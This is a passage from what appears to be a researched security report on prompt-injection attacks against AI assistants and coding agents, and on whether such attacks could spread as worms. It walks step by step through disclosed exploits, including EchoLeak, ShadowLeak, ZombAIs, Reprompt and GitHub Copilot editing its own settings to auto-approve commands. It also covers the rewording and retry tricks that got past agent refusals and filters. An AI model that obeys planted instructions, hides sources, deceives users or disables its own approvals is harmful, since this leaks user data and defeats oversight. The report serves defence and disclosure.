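In its June post, Microsoft credited Rehberger as the first to find this class of attack, along with Måløy and another researcher, Gal Zror. It also described two checks in Microsoft 365 Copilot. In the first, classifiers trained to recognise prompt injection inspect content before Copilot saves it and remove anything that looks malicious. The second, called Task Adherence, compares each explicit memory write with what the user was trying to do.

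Task Adherence is, in principle, well suited to detecting delayed tool invocation. A user who answers "yes" when Copilot asks whether a biography was helpful has not asked it to remember a rule about passwords. The check should detect this mismatch if it examines the whole exchange. If it examines only the last message and the requested tool call, a bare "yes" could appear to authorize almost any call. Microsoft gives no figures for how often either check fails.

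The check also covers only explicit writes to memory. Copilot can personalise its answers from chat history too, under an update that Microsoft (2025) announced in September 2025 and was still scheduling a year later. Copilot may infer details from old chats without a request to the memory tool, so it is less clear what Task Adherence would compare. The classifiers might catch malicious text there, since Microsoft says they apply to memories in general.

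Microsoft had changed its position on logging by June. In April, Rehberger objected that Copilot's memory was on by default with no audit record. He quoted Microsoft documentation that memory actions "don't generate audit log entries in Purview", Microsoft's compliance and auditing product. That sentence was still in the documentation on 14 May. In the June post, Microsoft said that Copilot records memory updates in an organisation's audit logs, and that analysts can search for the MemoryUpdated field in its security products Defender and Sentinel.

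Organisations that use those products can therefore now see when Copilot's memory changed. Both statements could be accurate, because they concern different products. The June announcement does not establish that an administrator looking only in Purview would find the entries, or that memory updates from before the change left any record.

An investigator tracing a worm needs to know which email or document changed a memory, as well as when it changed. Microsoft describes the goal as a full trail from the source content to the memory to its later effects. Without the link from source to memory, an investigator might find the same malicious instruction in the memories of two employees' assistants and be unable to tell whether one assistant infected the other or both read the same web page.

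The documents also conflict on retention. According to the June post, memory follows the same retention rules as email and chat. According to the May version of the documentation, administrators' retention policies do not apply to memory, so a rule that deletes chats after three months leaves the memories in place. Microsoft may have changed the product in the meantime. Automatic deletion would limit how long an unnoticed malicious memory could work.

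Microsoft also set out five design principles:

- Save a memory only when it reflects what the user intended, and record where it came from.
- Enforce access limits in ordinary software, because instructions to the model are not a reliable barrier.
- Check a memory again before using it, since it may be out of date or someone may have tampered with it.
- Give security teams a record of each change and its cause.
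- Let users see, edit and delete what the assistant remembers.

The first principle is close to Rehberger's advice. He accepts automatic saving when the user's original message clearly asks for it, and would otherwise have the assistant suggest a memory and wait for approval. According to TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts*, Forcepoint, another security company, proposes attaching a source and a risk score to every memory, and holding a new one for confirmation if it contradicts an old one. These measures would make a malicious memory easier to catch, though a user who approves suggestions without reading them would let it through. Microsoft says it is still working toward its principles, so they are weaker evidence of protection than the checks and logs it says are already running.

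### What memory contributes to a worm

A malicious memory keeps an attacker's instructions in an assistant but does not spread them to other assistants. In Microsoft 365 Copilot, the memory stays in one person's mailbox, and other people's assistants do not read it.

Memory would help a worm spread if it also affected what the assistant writes to other people. A saved instruction could tell an assistant to add a hidden paragraph to every report it drafts, and that paragraph could tell any assistant that reads the report to save the same instruction. An attacker could instead save a short instruction to fetch longer ones from elsewhere.

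The benefit could be large because instructions in memory outlast a single conversation. In the earlier example of a firm where 80% of staff use the same vulnerable assistant, each item sent causes 0.04 new infections on average, so an infected assistant must send more than 25 items for R to exceed 1. Instructions that last for one conversation might get into two items, which gives an R of 0.08. If the instructions are in memory and the user sends eight items a week, R passes 1 after a little over three weeks. These values are assumed, but with other plausible values R would still depend heavily on whether an infection lasts an hour or a month.

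Using memory also adds a step where the text can degrade. The assistant rewrites the instructions as a memory, then writes them again in a message. If each rewriting makes the instructions 20% less likely to work, as assumed earlier, two rewritings per hop make them 36% less likely to work. The firm's outbreak would then end after about six cases on average instead of ten or eleven. An attacker can reduce the loss by dictating the exact wording to save, as Rehberger did, but that wording also has to fit in the short notes that memory tools are built to store.

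The assistant must also have both memory and a way to reach other people. Rehberger notes on Embrace The Red that Copilot products differ in their tools, and that the one in Outlook had no memory when he last checked, some months before his 2026 write-up. A memory saved in one Copilot product does little to help a worm spread by email if the product that writes the email never loads it.

Shared memory can carry instructions to another person without any message. Habler discusses this in connection with MemoryTrap, a now-fixed flaw that Cisco found in Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. Help Net Security introduces MemoryTrap as an example of how one poisoned memory can spread across sessions, users and subagents (helper agents that a main agent starts for part of a task). In the interview, Habler says the attack reached Claude Code's persistent memory and other sources of instructions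 that it trusts. He describes spread to other users as a possibility when systems share context.

Cisco says an attacker could use a poisoned coding agent to spread insecure practices to team members who use the same tools. A colleague who copies a weak password check receives bad code but not the attacker's instructions. It would be a step towards a worm if the agent wrote those instructions into a project file and the colleague's agent then read and followed them.

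MINJA, an academic attack presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, could let an attacker poison an agent's memory without planting a document. The attacker asks the agent a series of questions that leave a malicious record in its memory, and the agent retrieves that record when answering a later question. Across three models, MINJA planted records more than 95% of the time and changed later behaviour more than 70% of the time. TechRadar, citing a January 2026 paper on agents that handle health records, cautions that these figures came from idealised conditions. The attack can reach another person only if several users share the agent's memory.

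If an agent copies malicious instructions from an email into a shared memory and a colleague's agent obeys them, the instructions have made one hop, but they are not yet a worm that keeps spreading. Every other agent that uses the memory can read the same entry, so the attack may affect the whole team without another copy. The instructions can reach people outside the team only if one of those agents writes them somewhere that an outsider's assistant will read.

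## Disclosed exploits: emails, invitations and documents that act without a click

Most of the attacks on Copilot's memory began when the victim uploaded a file or asked for a summary of a web page. A worm can start more easily if a stranger can send the victim malicious text directly. Anyone with a person's address can send them an email or a calendar invitation, and many assistants read both. In 2024 a researcher attacked Copilot by email, though the victim still had to click a link. Since 2025, researchers have published attacks on Copilot, ChatGPT and Gemini that need no click.

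### What zero-click covers

The term "zero-click" comes from attacks on phones, where a message can take over the device as it arrives. An email aimed at an assistant usually takes effect only when the victim asks the assistant for something and the software puts the email into the context window while answering. The victim never needs to open the email or know that it exists. The attack still counts as zero-click because asking for something is ordinary use of the assistant.

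Descriptions of the best-known case, EchoLeak, differ on whether the user has to ask Copilot anything. Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, writes that Copilot scans a user's emails in the background, which suggests the attack could start by itself. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, a case study from George Washington University, assume a user who occasionally asks Copilot to summarise recent mail or find information about a project. Both could be right if Copilot's software indexes mail in advance but the model reads it only when a question requires it, in which case the attack would still depend on the user asking such a question.

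Whether the model reads the attacker's text depends on how the assistant looks things up. An assistant that searches a large mailbox may never select the malicious email. The security company Checkmarx notes that a determined attacker would work on getting the email selected, and mentions RAG (retrieval-augmented generation) spraying, which fills an email with text on many subjects so that it matches more questions. A calendar invitation hardly needs this technique, because if the victim asks what meetings she has this week, the assistant fetches them all, including the attacker's.

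Researchers also differ in how they classify attacks by what the victim has to do. Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025), in *Invitation Is All You Need!*, call their attacks on Gemini "1/2-click", because the user has to ask about her emails or meetings but does so several times a day. *Pwn the Enterprise*, the announcement of a talk by the security company Zenity, defines a one-click attack as one that needs a single ill-advised action, such as following a link, and a zero-click attack as one against which the victim has no practical defence. Zenity's definition is probably the most useful for an employer, because it separates attacks that staff can learn to avoid from those they can't, such as attacks triggered by asking about their meetings.

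### EchoLeak, step by step

Aim Labs, Aim Security's research group, spent about three months figuring out how Microsoft 365 Copilot works and reported EchoLeak to Microsoft in January 2025. Reddy and Gujral reconstruct the attack as follows.

1. The attacker sends an employee an email that contains only text, so a filter looking for malicious attachments finds none. The instructions read like a request to the employee, and Microsoft's classifier for prompt injection lets them through.
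2. Some time later, the employee asks Copilot about a subject that the email touches on. Copilot retrieves the email and puts it in the context window beside internal material.
3. The model follows the instructions. It picks out sensitive details and writes them into a web address in its answer. Copilot normally removed outside links from answers, but its filter missed a less common way of writing them.
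4. A link would still need a click, so the instructions ask for an image at that address instead. The chat window loads images automatically.
5. The browser has a list of servers from which Copilot's page may load images, and the attacker's server isn't on it. But a Microsoft Teams preview service is on the list, and it fetches whatever address it receives. It fetches the attacker's, with the stolen details inside.
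6. The email also tells Copilot not to mention it as a source. The employee sees a normal answer, perhaps with a broken image.

Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, calls this an "LLM scope violation", in which text from an outsider makes the model use data that the outsider has no right to see. The model followed the instructions in the outsider's email. It collected the details, put them in the address of an image and left out the source. The weaknesses in the link filter and the Teams service were ordinary web security problems, and the theft would have failed if the filter had been more thorough or the service more restrictive. A maker can fix such gaps one by one without making the model any less likely to obey an email.

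Microsoft classed the flaw as critical. It scored 9.3 out of 10 on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), according to The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction*. Microsoft tried to fix it in April 2025, found further problems in May and completed the fix on its own servers that month, so customers had nothing to install. Aim Security published its findings on 11 June. Its co-founder, Adir Gruss, told Goldman that the fix had taken a very long time for a repair of this kind, partly because the flaw was novel.

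A Microsoft spokesperson told Goldman that the company had dealt with the flaw before it affected any customers. SC Media reports that Microsoft also said nobody had exploited it in the wild. Microsoft runs the service, so it is in the best position to know. Outsiders have little to check the statement against, because the attack was designed so that the victim would see at most a broken image.

With EchoLeak, Aim Labs removed the click from an attack on a widely used workplace assistant that had several defences in place. Reddy and Gujral call it the first known prompt injection to steal data from a production AI system, but similar attacks had been reported earlier. Embrace The Red's *Microsoft Copilot* describes an exploit that Johann Rehberger reported to Microsoft in full in February 2024. A malicious email made Copilot look up other messages and hide their contents, as invisible characters,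 in a link to the attacker's site. In 2023, Rehberger had reported a leak through automatically loaded images in Bing Chat, and by Embrace The Red's account Microsoft was the first maker to fix that problem. Willison (2025) called EchoLeak an extended variant of thefts already seen in a dozen products.

EchoLeak could not have spread by itself. Reddy and Gujral point out that Copilot could not send email, so the attacker had to get the data out through an image. An attacker could have emailed more victims using stolen addresses, but the attacker, not Copilot, would have been sending the copies.

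Aim Security warned that any application built on a language model might have the same weakness if it accepts untrusted input. The company sells protection against such attacks, so it has a commercial interest in giving this warning, but other companies' findings soon supported it.

### ShadowLeak: data that leaves from OpenAI's servers

EchoLeak sent data out through the victim's browser, which nearly blocked it. Radware's *ShadowLeak* describes an attack that did not use the victim's browser. The attack targeted Deep Research, a ChatGPT agent that reads sources for five to thirty minutes and then writes a report. Users can connect the agent to Gmail.

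The attacker sends an email with instructions in tiny or white text. The user asks Deep Research to search the day's emails for information about a new employee. The agent reads the attacker's email along with a genuine one from the personnel department, takes the employee's name and address, and opens a URL that contains them. Because the request comes from OpenAI's servers, it bypasses the employer's firewall and browser policies. OpenAI limited the URLs from which ChatGPT's answers could load images, but Radware found no comparable limit on the pages the agent could open.

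Radware's first emails didn't work. The agent refused a plain order to send personal data to an outside address, even when Radware wrote that the user had asked for this. When Radware named the agent's browsing tool, the agent sometimes tried to use it, but the request often failed or went out without the data. Radware succeeded by telling the agent to keep trying and to encode the data first, supposedly for safety. The software that carried out the request then received only a harmless-looking string. Radware reports that this worked every time in repeated tests but doesn't say how many it ran.

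These failures are useful evidence about whether assistants obey an attacker's instructions. An attacker can test different wordings on their own account and send only the best one. A worm then has to preserve that wording when it copies itself. The sample email that Radware published is several hundred words long, many of them meant to reassure or hurry the agent. An assistant that summarised the email would probably drop the sentences that made it work.

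Radware reported the flaw on 18 June 2025. OpenAI fixed it in early August without telling Radware, then acknowledged it on 3 September. SecurityWeek's *ChatGPT Targeted in Server-Side Data Theft Attack* also reports the fix. Radware demonstrated the attack only through Gmail, but expects the same method to work through files, calendars, chat messages and code repositories connected to Deep Research. It described the attack as needing no user action, which is true apart from the user's request for a report. The agent sent data to a server and did not message anyone else. Radware addressed self-copying in a later attack on ChatGPT, ZombieAgent.

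### AgentFlayer: one company, six products

Zenity presented AgentFlayer, a set of attacks on six products, at the Black Hat security conference in August 2025. The attacks suggest that many kinds of ordinary business records can carry instructions.

Zenity's *AgentFlayer* claims that an attacker needed only the victim's email address to take over a ChatGPT session, reach her Google Drive and alter ChatGPT's memory. News reports differ on how the attacker's instructions reached ChatGPT. eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Vulnerable to ‘Silent Hijacking,’ Security Researchers Warn* describes an email, while The Decoder's *Agent-based AI systems face growing threats from zero-click and one-click exploits* describes invisible text in documents. They may be covering different attacks, since Zenity Labs' *Security Research* lists one post on ChatGPT's connections to other services and another on a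 range of zero-click and one-click methods.

Zenity also extracted entire customer databases from agents built with Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for companies that want their own agents. Instructions in a ticket from Jira, a task-tracking program, made the coding assistant Cursor leak passwords or keys from the developer's files. Emails and calendar invitations made Gemini and Microsoft 365 Copilot try to deceive their own users.

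Zenity counts the attacks on ChatGPT, Copilot Studio, Cursor and Salesforce Einstein as full zero-click takeovers. *Pwn the Enterprise* lists Gemini and Microsoft 365 Copilot separately, as new results, so that label may not fit every attack. The Jerusalem Post reports that OpenAI patched ChatGPT after hearing from Zenity, which is some evidence that the attack was real.

Zenity attacked Salesforce Einstein, an assistant for sales and customer-service staff, by putting instructions in customer records. Einstein responded by changing other customers' contact details so that messages meant for them would go to the attacker. Because Einstein read from and wrote to a shared database, colleagues' assistants might later read the altered records. Only the changed addresses are known to have been written to the records, but if Einstein could also have written free text there, the records could have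 carried a worm from one assistant to another.

### The Gemini invitation study

*Invitation Is All You Need!* describes what a hijacked assistant can reach more fully than the other disclosures do. Nassi and colleagues attacked the web and mobile versions of Google's Gemini, and Gemini in Google Assistant, by putting instructions in the title of a calendar invitation, the subject of an email or the name of a shared file. They ran all the tests on their own accounts.

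Gemini works as a group of agents. A main model receives the user's request and passes parts of it to helpers for services such as calendar, email and smart-home devices. As a safeguard, a helper can't start another helper. But the main model reads what each helper returns, including the malicious title when the user asks about her meetings. The title contains an instruction to open the windows after a common reply, such as "thanks". When the user thanks Gemini, the main model starts the smart-home helper, which opens the windows. This is delayed tool invocation again, used to pass control from one tool to another.

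The researchers switched on a boiler and lights in the same way. On Android phones, Gemini could also open other apps. It joined a Zoom call that showed the victim on camera, and it opened a web address containing the titles of six of her meetings. Using an email instead of an invitation, the researchers extracted the subject line of another email.

Delivery depends on the victim's calendar settings. Google Calendar can add invitations from everyone, only from known senders, or only after the user has responded. The researchers think most people keep the default. They also point out that a former partner or a colleague may count as a known sender under the second setting.

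#### How the risk ratings work

Nassi and colleagues adapted their ratings from a security standard for cars. An attack's impact is the worst of its four scores for financial, operational, safety and privacy harm. Its likelihood is the average of six ratings from 0 to 3. Most of the attacks need a laptop (3), a graduate's computing skills (2), no particular timing (3), only the victim's email address (2), less than a day's preparation (3) and a routine question from the user (2). The average is 2.5, which is very likely on their scale.

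None of the six ratings measures how often Gemini follows the planted instructions, so an invitation that worked one time in fifty would score the same as one that worked every time. *The Promptware Kill Chain*, which Nassi co-wrote, acknowledges that asking about the calendar does not guarantee that the instructions take effect. "Very likely" therefore means that the attack is easy to attempt. An estimate of R requires the probability that Gemini follows the instructions, which the rating doesn't provide.

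The study rates four of its 14 threats as critical: the Zoom call, the opened windows, the theft of emails, and a worm. It rates another two as very high and four as high. Ten of the 14, or 71%, are therefore rated high or above, although the paper gives 73%, perhaps because its table has two rows for the Zoom attack. The abstract counts all 14 as demonstrated, but the text reports no separate experiment for phishing, disinformation or the worm.

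The worm is a hypothetical scenario that builds on the theft of emails. It would collect the victim's contacts, send them to the attacker's server through the browser, and generate emails to those contacts containing the same instructions. The paper does not specify whether Gemini or the server would write and send these emails. If the server did, Gemini would only supply the address list for an automated mailing and would not copy the instructions itself. The critical rating is based on the privacy harm and how easily an attacker can send the first email, so it is not evidence that the worm would spread.

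The researchers reported their findings to Google on 22 February 2025. In a statement for the paper that June, Google said it had deployed three kinds of defence: more requests for confirmation before sensitive actions, stricter handling of web addresses, and classifiers to detect prompt injection. It also called the techniques "theoretical", although the researchers had filmed the attacks.

Nassi and colleagues expect their proposed defences, which include a ban on starting new tools after reading outside content, to reduce every risk to medium or lower. They based this estimate on rescoring the attacks, on the assumption that an attacker would then need AI expertise, a cluster of graphics processors and inside knowledge of the defences. The estimate may be too optimistic, because Radware got past OpenAI's safeguards in the same year by rewording an email, although those safeguards were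 not the ones the study proposes.

### Copilot in 2026

In three of the Copilot flaws published in 2026, the assistant's output went to different places: into replies, onto the victim's screen, and into messages from the victim to herself.

Håkon Måløy, who also found the web-page attack on Copilot's memory, discovered CVE-2026-55145 in Copilot for Outlook. According to iTnews, hidden instructions in an outsider's email could change meeting times in Copilot's daily summary, insert internal material into a reply to the attacker, and give Copilot a fake tool result that made it report a cyberattack on the organisation.

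Microsoft's *CVE-2026-55145 Outlook Copilot Tampering Vulnerability*, dated 14 July 2026, gives the flaw a CVSS score of 6.3 and records no exploitation. It lists user interaction as required even though the attacker only has to send an email, so that field is a poor guide to whether an attack is zero-click. The advisory also requires administrators to turn on a feature that tags mail from external senders, so that Copilot can isolate the tagged text before the model reads it.

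The security company Permiso found that text added to an email could make Copilot's summary display a security alert written by the attacker. The alert appeared in Copilot's own window, where users are more likely to believe it than in a stranger's email. Results varied between Outlook's summary button, the Copilot pane and Copilot in Teams. The flaw's CVE entry, in GCVE's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), dates from March 2026 and records no exploitation. The attacker is trying to deceive the person who asked for the summary, and the assistant does not need to contact anyone else.

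Copilot Cowork is a Microsoft agent that carries out longer tasks with the user's own permissions. It asks for approval before it sends an email or a Teams message, unless the recipient is the user. PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* describes an attack that uses this exception to steal files. The user uploads a skill she found online, which is a file of instructions for some kind of task. Five of its 81 lines are malicious. When she asks for a recap of her week, Cowork collects download links that work for anyone who has them and puts them into the addresses of images in a Teams message to her. The links reach the attacker when she opens the message.

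The attack worked in all five of PromptArmor's trials, and the same text also worked with the more capable Claude Opus 4.7. It is zero-click only in a loose sense, because the user has to install the attacker's file, though PromptArmor says other sources could carry the instructions too. PromptArmor presented the attack as a risk of the product's design. It names no fix by Microsoft, only settings that stop people downloading files. Willison (2026), who linked to the report on 26 May, treated it as another example of how hard it is to stop agents from leaking data.

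### Two flaws that are easy to misclassify

SearchLeak (CVE-2026-42824), a Copilot flaw published in June 2026, requires one click and could expose a victim's emails, files and login codes. A thief who also has the victim's password can use a fresh code to enter an account. The victim has to follow a link to a genuine Microsoft address, which gives Copilot's search a malicious prompt. Tech Jack Solutions (2026) describes two further weaknesses, a timing flaw in a filter and a Bing service that relayed the data past the browser's restrictions. EchoLeak had used a Teams service to relay data in the same way a year earlier.

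Varonis, which discovered SearchLeak, called it critical. Microsoft rated it medium, with a score of 6.5, because the victim has to click a link, according to Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails* (2026). Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers. Because the prompt arrives in the link, the attack does not show that Copilot would have obeyed the same instructions in an email.

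Microsoft classifies CVE-2026-26144, an Excel flaw from March 2026, as cross-site scripting, an old kind of mistake in which a program displays outside content without removing code hidden in it. The flaw is easy to mistake for prompt injection because Microsoft warns that an attacker could make Copilot's Agent mode send data out without a click, according to the record in GCVE's *Microsoft Excel Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026). Microsoft classified the Outlook flaw and the summary flaw as command injection.

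Microsoft's description of the Excel flaw mentions Copilot only as the way the data leaves, and doesn't describe a model following instructions it reads. A hidden instruction might still have been part of the attack, since Microsoft credits an anonymous finder and gives few details, but the public record doesn't justify counting it as prompt injection. Excel users had to install an update, as with other software flaws.

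It is unclear whether the flaw can be exploited without a click. Microsoft's record gives it a severity score of 7.5 with no user interaction, while STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-26144* (2026) gives 4.7 with interaction required. The STAR Labs page also lists an adjusted score of 6.5. Adjustment never raises a score, so the 6.5 can't come from 4.7. It does match 7.5, so the page has probably mixed two versions of the record.

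### Which of these assistants could write to other people

The table compares the attacks by how the instructions get in and where the assistant's output goes.

| Attack | Product | Entry | Exit | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Email | Image request through a Teams service | Microsoft, May 2025 |
| ShadowLeak | ChatGPT Deep Research | Email | Web request from OpenAI's servers | OpenAI, August 2025 |
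| AgentFlayer | ChatGPT and five other products | Emails, invitations, documents, tickets, customer records | Leaked files and databases, altered records | OpenAI patched ChatGPT |
| Invitation study | Gemini | Invitation, email or shared file | Smart-home devices, Zoom, browser | Google, by June 2025 |
| CVE-2026-55145 | Copilot for Outlook | Email | Summaries and replies | Microsoft, July 2026, if the customer tags external mail |
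| SearchLeak | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Link that the victim follows | Web request through a Bing service | Microsoft, by June 2026 |
| Cowork attack | Copilot Cowork | Skill file that the user uploads | Images in a message to the user | PromptArmor names none |

Most of the routes these exploits use to send data out lead to the attacker's server, where no other assistant reads the data. Only a few of these products offered a way to put text where another person's assistant would find it.

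Copilot for Outlook came closest, because the attacker's email changed what Copilot wrote in a message to someone else. An attacker could try to make Copilot insert the instructions instead of internal material. However, a reply to the attacker's email goes back to the attacker. To reach a new victim, the instructions would have to affect a reply to several people, or stay in the context window while Copilot drafted a message to somebody else. Måløy's reported demonstration showed neither, although he got Copilot in Word to copy hidden instructions from one document to another.

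Microsoft's fix for the Outlook flaw may have the same weakness as Email-Bot's trusted-sender rule. It relies on a tag for mail from outside the organisation, and a copy sent by a colleague's assistant would presumably not have one.

The study did not test another possible route, through Gemini's calendar tools. The researchers made Gemini add events to the victim's own calendar, and they list scheduling a meeting with a colleague among its tasks. An invitation from a hijacked assistant could carry the instructions in its title, like the attacker's, and a title is short enough to copy exactly. Colleagues would probably also count as known senders. This would have required Gemini to invite other people without asking the user, and Google has since added more requests for confirmation.

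Copilot Cowork needs the user's approval to send messages to other people. PromptArmor's attack avoided that check by sending the message to the victim herself, and a copy of the instructions sent the same way would stay in her account. PromptArmor also found that Cowork's record of its actions never showed the contents of the malicious message, even when the user clicked on its entry. If the approval request for a message to a colleague also left out the contents, the user could approve a copy of the worm without seeing it.

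## Disclosed exploits: agents made to fetch and run an attacker's content

EchoLeak could make Copilot disclose an email, but not install a program on the victim's computer. Agents that operate a computer or write software can install programs, because they run commands with the user's permissions. Security researchers use the term "remote code execution" for an attack in which an outsider gets someone else's machine to run commands the outsider has chosen. The outsider can then do almost anything the user could at the keyboard.

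### Approval as the main safeguard

An attacker gains most from an agent's ability to run commands, because a program started that way can keep running after the model has finished its reply. Browsing also helps the attacker, because the agent can fetch further instructions from a web page. An agent that can edit its own settings may be able to remove the limits its maker placed on its other abilities.

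Makers therefore have agents ask the user before doing anything risky. GitHub's *Safeguarding VS Code against prompt injections* describes how this works in Visual Studio Code (VS Code), Microsoft's code editor, where the coding assistant GitHub Copilot can work as an agent. Copilot reads files without asking, because constant requests would be tedious, but it needs the user's confirmation for actions such as installing an extension. GitHub calls these confirmations the primary defence against prompt injection.

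A GitHub researcher found three ways to make Copilot do something harmful without the user's confirmation. Each time, he put instructions in a GitHub issue, a public report that anyone can file, and asked Copilot about it. Two of the attacks leaked his access token through Copilot's browsing tools. One of these worked because the software checked for trusted websites by matching text, so an untrusted address passed if it contained the right characters.

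The third attack used the file editor. Copilot saved each edit to disk before showing the buttons to keep or undo it. Some settings take effect as soon as the file changes, so Copilot opened the calculator before the researcher could review the edit. Security researchers often open the calculator to prove that they could have run a harmful program.

### Claude and the remote-control program

In October 2024, Anthropic released a preview of computer use, which let Claude operate a desktop by looking at screenshots and running commands. Within days, Johann Rehberger made Claude install a program that gave him control of the machine. He called the compromised machine a ZombAI, after "zombie", the usual name for a computer that an attacker controls remotely.

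Embrace The Red's *ZombAIs* describes how Rehberger sent Claude to a web page he had prepared. The page first told Claude to use a command to download a program, and Claude objected that the address was untrusted. Rehberger then rewrote the page to ask Claude, in one plain sentence, to download and start a supposed support tool. Claude clicked the link. When it could not find the file in the download folder, it searched the disk, gave the file permission to run and started it. The program connected to Rehberger's server and waited for commands.

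Willison (2024), in *ZombAIs*, called the attack pretty much the simplest thing that could work. Anthropic had warned users to isolate Claude from sensitive data because of prompt injection, according to TechRadar's *Claude AI and other systems could be vulnerable*. Rehberger chose the machine and the page himself and reported no success rate, so his demonstration showed only that the attack was possible with that preview.

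It also showed how an agent's competence can help an attacker. The page contained nothing about where the file would end up or what permissions it needed, and Claude worked out both. An attacker who writes ordinary malware has to anticipate how these details vary between computers. Once the program was running, it no longer needed Claude, so training Claude to ignore the page would not have disconnected the machines already captured.

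### ChatGPT and the numbered orders

Rehberger also set up a remote instruction channel without installing any program. His SpAIware attack had used ChatGPT's memory to store instructions for leaking conversations. This time, as Embrace The Red's *AI Domination* describes, the stored instructions made ChatGPT fetch new ones.

1. The user asks ChatGPT to look at a GitHub issue. Text in the issue makes ChatGPT save a standing instruction to memory.
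2. When the user starts another conversation, ChatGPT reads the memory, opens a web page and follows the orders on it.
3. ChatGPT adds one to a counter in its memory, so that next time it opens the next page in a numbered series.
4. The attacker publishes further orders on those pages whenever they like.

Rehberger needed the counter because ChatGPT kept copies of pages it had already opened, so a fixed address would have returned old orders. He planned for ChatGPT to check once a day, but for the demonstration he had it check at the start of each conversation. One order changed the user's name in memory. Another made ChatGPT draw a picture of the user based on false memories planted by earlier orders.

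When a prompt injection might be present, OpenAI let ChatGPT open only addresses that OpenAI considered safe. Its list included GitHub, so Rehberger put his instructions in GitHub issues. He couldn't use GitHub to receive stolen data, because only its owner, Microsoft, can read its server logs. But the list also included a Microsoft storage service whose customers can see requests to their own accounts, so Rehberger opened an account there to receive the data. A list of reputable websites offers limited protection if it includes sites where strangers can publish content or read logs.

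Rehberger reported this to OpenAI in early October 2024. He recommended that ChatGPT ask before saving a memory and stop using tools automatically once untrusted text was in the conversation. More than a year later, SecurityWeek's *‘ZombieAgent’ Attack Let Researchers Take Over ChatGPT* reported that Radware had also planted lasting instructions in ChatGPT's memory.

Unlike the program on Claude's machine, the channel worked only while the user was using ChatGPT, and each command took effect only if the model followed it.

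### Reprompt: one click and a series of requests

Varonis' *Reprompt* (2026) describes an attack that kept a channel open to Microsoft's Copilot Personal without planting anything in memory. The attack started when the victim clicked a link to Copilot's real website. The link contained a prompt, which Copilot ran in the victim's logged-in session as soon as the page loaded.

The prompt instructed Copilot to contact Varonis's server and continue with whatever the server returned. Each response instructed Copilot to supply one piece of information, such as the user's location or a summary of the latest conversation. Copilot put the answer in the address of its next request, and the server returned the next instruction. An attacker could base each instruction on the previous answers, for instance by requesting business details after learning where the victim worked.

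Copilot's safeguard removed private details from web requests, but only on the first attempt. In one test, Copilot stripped a secret phrase from an address, then sent the phrase intact on the second try. Varonis therefore got around the safeguard by having Copilot do everything twice.

The exchange continued even if the victim closed the tab immediately. According to Ars Technica's *A single click mounted a covert, multistage attack against Copilot* (2026), Varonis obtained the target's name, location and details of events from the chat history. Scanning the link with software could not have revealed these thefts in advance, because the server requested most of the data later.

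An attacker could take only data that Copilot Personal could reach, though Varonis writes that there was no limit to the amount or type. Microsoft 365 Copilot was not affected. The attack as demonstrated saved nothing to memory, so an attacker would presumably have needed another click once the exchange ended. According to BeyondMachines, Varonis reported the flaw to Microsoft on 31 August 2025, and Microsoft patched it on 13 January 2026.

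### How GitHub Copilot could switch off its own approvals

In the summer of 2025, Rehberger found that Copilot in VS Code could give itself permission to run commands (CVE-2025-53773). Embrace The Red's *GitHub Copilot* explains the attack as follows.

1. The attacker puts instructions in something Copilot will read, such as a source code file, a web page or a GitHub issue.
2. The developer asks Copilot about it.
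3. Copilot follows the instructions and edits a settings file in the developer's project. It does not need approval, because it may write files in the project freely.
4. The edit turns on an experimental option that approves every later action automatically. VS Code included this option in its standard version, and it takes effect at once.
5. Copilot runs the attacker's command. The instructions can include different commands for Windows, macOS and Linux.

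Each rule seems reasonable by itself, because a coding agent has to edit files and some developers want to skip confirmations. The mistake was to store that option in a file the agent could edit. Rehberger also made the attack work with instructions invisible to the developer, but less reliably. Models often refused them, and VS Code usually warned about the unusual characters.

Rehberger reported the flaw on 29 June 2025. Microsoft was already tracking it, and two other researchers, Markus Vervier and Ari Marzuk, found it independently. Microsoft released a fix on 12 August. The flaw's CVE entry, Microsoft's *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025), rates it 7.8 out of 10. The entry lists only Visual Studio 2022 as affected, although Rehberger demonstrated the attack in VS Code, a different program.

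The entry also includes an assessment by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, that records no exploitation. CISA made that assessment on 13 August 2025, one day after Microsoft published the flaw, so it is weak evidence about whether anyone exploited the flaw later.

According to GitHub's account of the repairs, VS Code stopped letting the agent edit files outside the open project, which blocks the attack that GitHub's researcher found. That change alone would not have blocked Rehberger's attack, because his settings file was inside the project. When GitHub published its account, it was still testing a further protection that requires confirmation before the agent edits any sensitive file.

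Researchers kept finding ways around the approvals. In December, veganmosfet (2025) showed in *RCE via Indirect Prompt Injection in VSCode with Github Copilot* that asking Copilot to summarise a downloaded project could still lead to code execution. The security company PromptArmor got Copilot's command-line version to download and run malware without approval. PromptArmor reports in *GitHub Copilot CLI Downloads and Executes Malware* that GitHub confirmed the finding but called it "a known issue that does not present a significant security risk".

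GitHub also found that models often ignored malicious instructions at first, and that attackers had to use methods similar to jailbreaking. But VS Code runs its models on a setting that makes them answer the same prompt more consistently. This is useful for programming, but it also makes an attack that works once more likely to work again with the same wording. It helps a worm only partly, because the next developer's context window will contain different files.

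### Similar flaws in Cursor, Amazon Q, Kiro and Amp

Several other coding agents had similar weaknesses at about the same time. Three of these weaknesses involved the settings for MCP servers, the programs that give an agent extra tools. Each server's settings include the command that starts it, so an agent that can add a server can run any command.

| Product | Entry | Privilege gained | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
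| Cursor | Outside data from a connected service, such as a Slack message | Runs a command by adding an MCP server | Version 1.3, July 2025, or 1.3.9 by another account |
| Amazon Q | Comment in a source code file | Runs commands through a search tool that needed no approval | July 2025 |
| Kiro | Comment in a source code file | Approves all commands in advance, or adds an MCP server | Version 0.1.42, August 2025, for one of two modes |
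| Amp | Comment in a source code file | Approves chosen commands in advance, or adds an MCP server | Within days of a report in July 2025 |

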